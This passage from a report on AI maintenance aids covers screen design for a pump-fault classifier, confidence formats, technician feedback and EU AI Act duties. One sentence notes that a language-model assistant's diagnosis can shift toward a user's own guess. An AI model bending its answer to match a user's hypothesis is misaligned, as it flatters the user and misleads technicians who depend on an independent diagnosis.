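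That difference fits the circuit-board results, where people could check what the AI had highlighted. For the pump, a fluent paragraph about bearing wear would be an explanation of the first kind. A link to the parts catalogue page that lists the number of balls in the bearing would give the technician something to check, if they have time to open it and it covers pump 4871.

### How far the results apply to technicians

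Few of these experiments involved people who repair machines:

| Study | Participants | Was it their usual kind of work? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | 48 factory workers | Yes | Accuracy, speed, reliance |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | 113 radiologists | Yes | Accuracy, speed, reliance |
| Müller and colleagues | 60 university volunteers | No | Accuracy, speed, eye movements |
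| *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* | 30 students in the two groups compared | No | Speed, workload, mistaken replacements |
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | 24 engineering students | No | Accuracy, speed, reliance, trust |
| Robatto Simard and colleagues | 9 maintenance experts | Yes | Opinions and intentions |
| Srinivasan and Thomason, diagnosis | Doctors, 20 per condition | Partly, since they saw only written symptoms | Accuracy, reliance, trust |
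| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 NASA researchers | Partly, since they had not chosen or read the papers | Trust, editing, usability |

The factory workers are the closest to technicians of anyone whose decisions the researchers measured, but they inspected products and did not diagnose breakdowns. The mining experts do work in maintenance, but nobody measured their decisions. None of these studies shows whether an explanation helps a working technician find the right fault in a real machine.

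One finding that is more likely to carry over to maintenance is that people in the chocolate experiments stopped searching too early after a misplaced cue. Müller and colleagues cite similar results from mammography, luggage screening and surgery. A technician who opens the wrong bearing first could easily stop too early as well. Technicians have one safeguard that people inspecting photographs lack, because a pump with an undetected fault will keep vibrating after they close it up.

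The size of the gain at Siemens is less likely to carry over. A worker there could check a highlighted spot on screen in a few seconds. In the earlier example, checking the pump's bearing takes an hour, so technicians may have to decide whether to believe the explanation before they can test it. In that respect, they are more like the radiologists, who gained less from heatmaps and accepted about half of the AI's mistakes.

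## What to show during the job and what to keep on record

A technician choosing which cover to open on the vibrating pump needs much less detail than an engineer or an accident investigator. So designers can put a few lines on the first screen, let the technician open more detail, and store the rest.

### The first screen

For pump 4871, the first screen could replace the three bare percentages with this:

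- **Most likely:** damaged bearing outer race.
- **Also possible:** misalignment, cavitation, or a fault this software does not know.
- **For the bearing:** the recording contains 94 knocks a second, the rate expected from this pump's eight-ball bearing.
- **Against:** a fitter replaced a bearing on this pump in February. The work order does not say which one.
- **Not known:** inlet pressure, vibration at 59 cycles a second, and how bad any damage is.
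- **Check next:** inlet pressure, 5 minutes. Stop and isolate the pump before fitting the gauge.

The line about knocks describes the pump. Calling it "the classifier's reason" would be misleading unless an engineer had tested whether the classifier responds to the knocks.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), a review of how people rely on language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues describe designs that save space by explaining the alternatives only when the system's confidence falls below a threshold. But a classifier can be very confident when the real fault is not among its classes. One line of alternatives takes up little room, so the pump's screen should always show it.

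The inlet pressure check comes first because, as calculated earlier, it takes little time relative to its chance of finding the fault. The safety instruction belongs on the same line because the technician may start work without reading anything else.

### Details that open on request

Tapping the figure of 94 knocks could open a plot of the envelope spectrum. The plot should mark the measured peak and the range expected for an eight-ball bearing, about 92.5 to 96.3 Hz, so that the technician can see whether the peak falls within it. The raw waveform, with its 200,000 values, can stay in the stored record.

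The mine study described earlier gives some support for offering a plot. Robatto Simard and colleagues asked their nine experts to rank four explanations of a predicted service date:

1. the remaining engine-hours alone;
2. the hours with a confidence figure;
3. a plain-English description of both, with a suggested action;
4. the same information with a graph of the possible dates and a timeline.

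The researchers expected the experts to prefer the third version, but six of the nine preferred the fourth. Two found its graph hard to understand. The experts were supervisors, planners and data specialists who took part by video call, so their ranking does not show that technicians want the graph first. The ranking fits a design that shows the plain-English version first and puts the graph one tap away.

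A tap on "eight-ball bearing" should open the right row of the parts catalogue, with the column headings and the serial numbers the row covers, rather than the whole catalogue, which the technician would have to search.

When the software shows similar past cases, it should include what technicians found inside the machine. It should also list wrong diagnoses and cases that nobody confirmed, because showing only correct diagnoses makes the new one look more reliable than it is.

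### What to store for later

The stored record needs the complete data trace described earlier and an exact copy of the screen. Software that rebuilds the screen later from a newer model or manual may show something the technician never saw. The record should also show which details the technician opened, which checks they made and what they found.

Keeping the vibration recording lets an engineer later run a corrected classifier on the same data. Storage space is rarely a reason to discard it. At four bytes per value, a ten-second recording takes 0.8 megabytes, and the recordings for a thousand alarms take less than a gigabyte.

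No experiment described so far tested these layers with technicians repairing real machines. The closest evidence varies a good deal:

| Design choice | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Alternatives and reasons for doubt on the first screen | Doctors relied on an AI more appropriately when software gave reasons for doubt at moments of high trust |
| A fact the technician can verify | Factory workers who could compare a highlighted spot with a reference photograph overruled most AI errors, but nobody tested the photograph separately |
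| The next check on the first screen | No direct evidence |
| A plot on request | Mine staff's stated preferences |
| The exact manual passage on request | Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers |
| Similar cases on request | No direct evidence |
| A copy of the screen in the record | No direct evidence; the reason is that investigators need it |

### Five ways to express confidence

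The mock-up above leaves out the 70%. Designers could express the system's confidence in several ways:

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70%" | Looks precise even if nobody has checked its calibration |
| Frequency | "7 of 10 similar cases had this defect" | Depends on which cases count as similar |
| Verbal grade | "Likely" | Different people read the word differently |
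| Set of candidates | "Outer race or misalignment" | A fault outside the set looks as if the system has ruled it out |
| Request for evidence | "More evidence needed: inlet pressure" | Does not indicate how strong the leading hypothesis is |

Unlike a percentage, a frequency shows how many cases it is based on. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%, while 70 out of 100 narrows the range to about 60% to 78%. However, a frequency should be shown only if it counts real cases. If a classifier outputs 0.70 and the software rewrites it as "7 of 10 similar cases", the technician will wrongly believe that ten similar pumps were inspected.

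Verbal grades fit on a small screen and are easy to say over a radio. The plant should define each grade by how often inspections confirm the diagnosis, for example 60% to 80% of the time for "likely". If a grade also depends on the number of past events, as in Raj's system, the screen should show that number.

Showing a set of candidate faults makes the technician less likely to fixate on one. But the conformal set in the earlier example left out cavitation, which is the first thing to check on this pump.

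"More evidence needed" is the only format that leads directly to an action. It becomes useless if the software shows it for every alarm, so it should appear only when a named check could change what the technician does next.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that indicators of certainty affect how much people over-rely on AI, but the experiments described earlier did not compare these five formats on a repair job. For pump 4871, the request for evidence is a sensible choice, with the candidates listed in order. Once the plant has compared such percentages with confirmed findings, the screen can show the figure one tap away, worded as "70%, if the pump has a fault". Until then, the screen should label it as a ranking score.

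### Gloves, noise and lost connections

Most of the experiments described earlier took place at a desk or computer. A technician may be wearing oily gloves beside a machine too loud for conversation while a production manager waits for an answer. The suggestions below are based on the technician's working conditions and lack direct evidence.

Gloves make typing slow and small buttons hard to press accurately. A tablet can offer a few large, widely spaced buttons, much like the single-key answers in DELTA, the locomotive repair aid. "Accept" and "Reject" should not be side by side, because pressing the wrong one would record the opposite of what the technician meant.

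Noise interferes with spoken input and audible warnings. Speech recognition could easily turn "fifteen" into "fifty", so the screen should display each spoken measurement and ask the technician to confirm it. A warning needs a visible signal as well as a sound.

If the evidence for the bearing diagnosis fits on a small screen but the evidence against it requires scrolling, many technicians will see only one side. Designers should shorten both rather than push either out of view.

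Time pressure limits how much evidence people will read, as it probably did in the PaperTrail experiment. This is another reason to put one useful check on the first screen instead of ten links.

**Lost connections** are common in basements, mines and steel buildings. The device should save the diagnosis, the plot and the relevant manual pages before the technician leaves the workshop. If the connection drops, the screen should show how old the data is, for example "Readings from 09:14. Offline since 09:31." Otherwise a normal temperature from half an hour ago looks like a current one. For findings entered offline, the device should store both the time of the observation and the time the entry is sent. Without the observation time, a check made at 10:00 and sent at 14:00 would appear to come after a repair made at noon.

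### Asking for the technician's hypothesis first

The software could prompt technicians to enter their own diagnosis before it shows its own. A technician who has heard the rattle of cavitation would then record cavitation before seeing that the software had diagnosed a bearing fault. When the two diagnoses agree, the agreement would be stronger evidence because neither was based on the other.

Answering the question also gives technicians practice. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves may lose both the skill and the motivation to solve problems. In maintenance, that would matter most when the software is used on an unfamiliar fault.

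If answering the question takes 30 seconds and a needless inspection of the bearing takes an hour, the question makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one such inspection in every 120 alarms. This calculation leaves out the irritation of answering when the cause is obvious, which may lead people to tap the first option every time. The plant could limit the question to cases where the next step is expensive, dangerous or hard to reverse. If a machine is in immediate danger, the software should show its warning at once.

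People may also defend a hypothesis once they have committed to it. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments cannot show how often this happens, because every doctor answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, which left no group for comparison.

With a language-model assistant, the order also matters because a user's guess can change the model's answer, as the hint tests described earlier showed. The software should store the assistant's diagnosis, then ask the technician for theirs, and only then show the two together.

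### Sending disagreements and findings back

When a technician rejects a diagnosis, the reason determines who can act on it. Four large buttons could cover most cases:

- **"Wrong machine or document"** goes to whoever maintains the equipment list and manuals.
- **"Reading looks wrong"** goes to the person responsible for the sensors.
- **"Checked, not found"** goes to the engineer who maintains the classifier, with the place the technician checked.
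- **"Found something else"** asks for the actual fault and goes to the same engineer.

A technician may reject a correct diagnosis after opening the wrong bearing, so an engineer should review rejections before anyone uses them to retrain the classifier.

Accepting the AI's diagnosis can do more harm, because it attracts no attention. Suppose the classifier reports an outer-race defect in 100 pumps and is right about 70 of them. Technicians inspect a random 40 of the bearings and find damage in 28. They replace the other 60 without examining them and close each job without changing the "fault found" entry, which the work-order form has already filled in with the AI's diagnosis.

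The database now holds 88 outer-race defects, the 28 confirmed ones and the 60 accepted ones. About 18 of the 60 are false. In general,

Recorded accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the classifier's real accuracy and *c* is the share of diagnoses that somebody checks. With *a* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.4, the recorded accuracy is 0.88. If nobody checks anything, it is 100%.

If engineers retrain the classifier on these records, a fifth of its examples of outer-race defects will come from pumps that don't have the defect. The next version will be more likely to call a misaligned pump a bearing fault. Recalibration makes the problem harder to notice, because an engineer who compares the stated 70% with the recorded 88% will conclude that the classifier is too cautious and raise its confidence.

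The form should therefore leave "fault found" blank and require a choice between "confirmed", "not found" and "not examined". The AI's diagnosis should go in a separate field so that nobody mistakes it for a finding. Engineers should train and calibrate the AI only on confirmed results, including some from the random sample of machines recommended earlier.

The technician should also get feedback on the diagnosis. A message such as "The workshop found a pit in the bearing you replaced on Tuesday" takes seconds to read and helps the technician judge how far to trust the system.

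### When EU law treats a maintenance aid as high-risk

The EU AI Act reserves its main requirements on transparency and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, the EU amended it with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table separates binding duties from guidance:

| Rule | Binding? | Applies to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4: staff training in AI | Yes | Companies that supply AI systems or use them at work | Already applies |
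| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including some in water and energy supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes | High-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Yes, once the Commission adopts them | High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
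| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Decisions about people based on most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines on classification | No | Interpretation of "high-risk" | Draft of May 2026 |
| Aviation agency's concept paper on machine learning | No | AI in aviation | Published in 2024 |

Article 4 applies even to an ordinary pump aid. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account people's experience and the setting. It does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

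AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

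A classifier sold to reduce downtime on a factory's water pump would therefore normally fall outside the category, but the same classifier has a safety purpose if the supplier sells it to keep a fire-fighting pump ready for use. If a wrong diagnosis leads a technician to open a casing under pressure, the definition does not make clear whether the danger comes from the software or from a skipped isolation procedure.

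The European Commission's examples help, though their classifications differ. Its page *High-risk AI in regulated products* treats software that detects wear in safety-related parts as having a safety function, but that example predates the amendment's entry into force. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as not high-risk, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of it. The page also excludes AI that helps people use a technical guide for network maintenance, a tool similar to an assistant that searches manuals. However, it classifies an AI-based pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk.

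These examples accompany draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out in their commentary on machines and robots that the guidelines create no new obligations.

### What Articles 13, 14 and 86 require

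Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include the expected accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

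Article 14, in the unofficial copy published by the consultancy DATUREX, requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice. An appropriate screen for the pump would support all three.

Neither article requires an explanation beside every diagnosis or sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. A supplier could meet Article 13's wording on explanations by providing good general instructions and still show a plausible but false reason on the screen. A plant that wants tested explanations should require them in the purchase contract.

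The Act generally requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months. That may be too short for maintenance, since years may pass before someone opens the pump again.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, so a technician cannot use it to demand the reasons for a pump diagnosis.

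The stored record could make Article 86 apply in another way, because Annex III also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance. If a plant used AI to score technicians by how often they rejected its diagnoses, and dismissed someone partly because of the score, that person could have a right to an explanation. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so its practical effect before then is uncertain. The plant can avoid the problem by using the feedback to improve the software and not to appraise staff.

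### Machinery and aircraft

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where they don't. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation that reflect both articles and the duties to keep logs, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. The amendment does not affect the separate route through Annex III, so an aid with a safety function at a waterworks could still fall under Articles 13 and 14 in December 2027.

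The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Its existing text requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate to operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why. This requirement concerns the machine's planned actions, so it would not cover a program that only proposes a diagnosis. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* notes that the regulation's health and safety requirements apply in full even though standards for AI in machinery are not yet available.

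For aviation, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. The amendment does not itself specify what an aircraft mechanic's screen must show.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed advice in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. It separates the explanations that users need during operation from those that developers and investigators need. The pump's first screen and stored record follow the same division. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications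 for trustworthy AI. Neither the concept paper nor the consultation draft creates a legal duty for a maintenance organisation.
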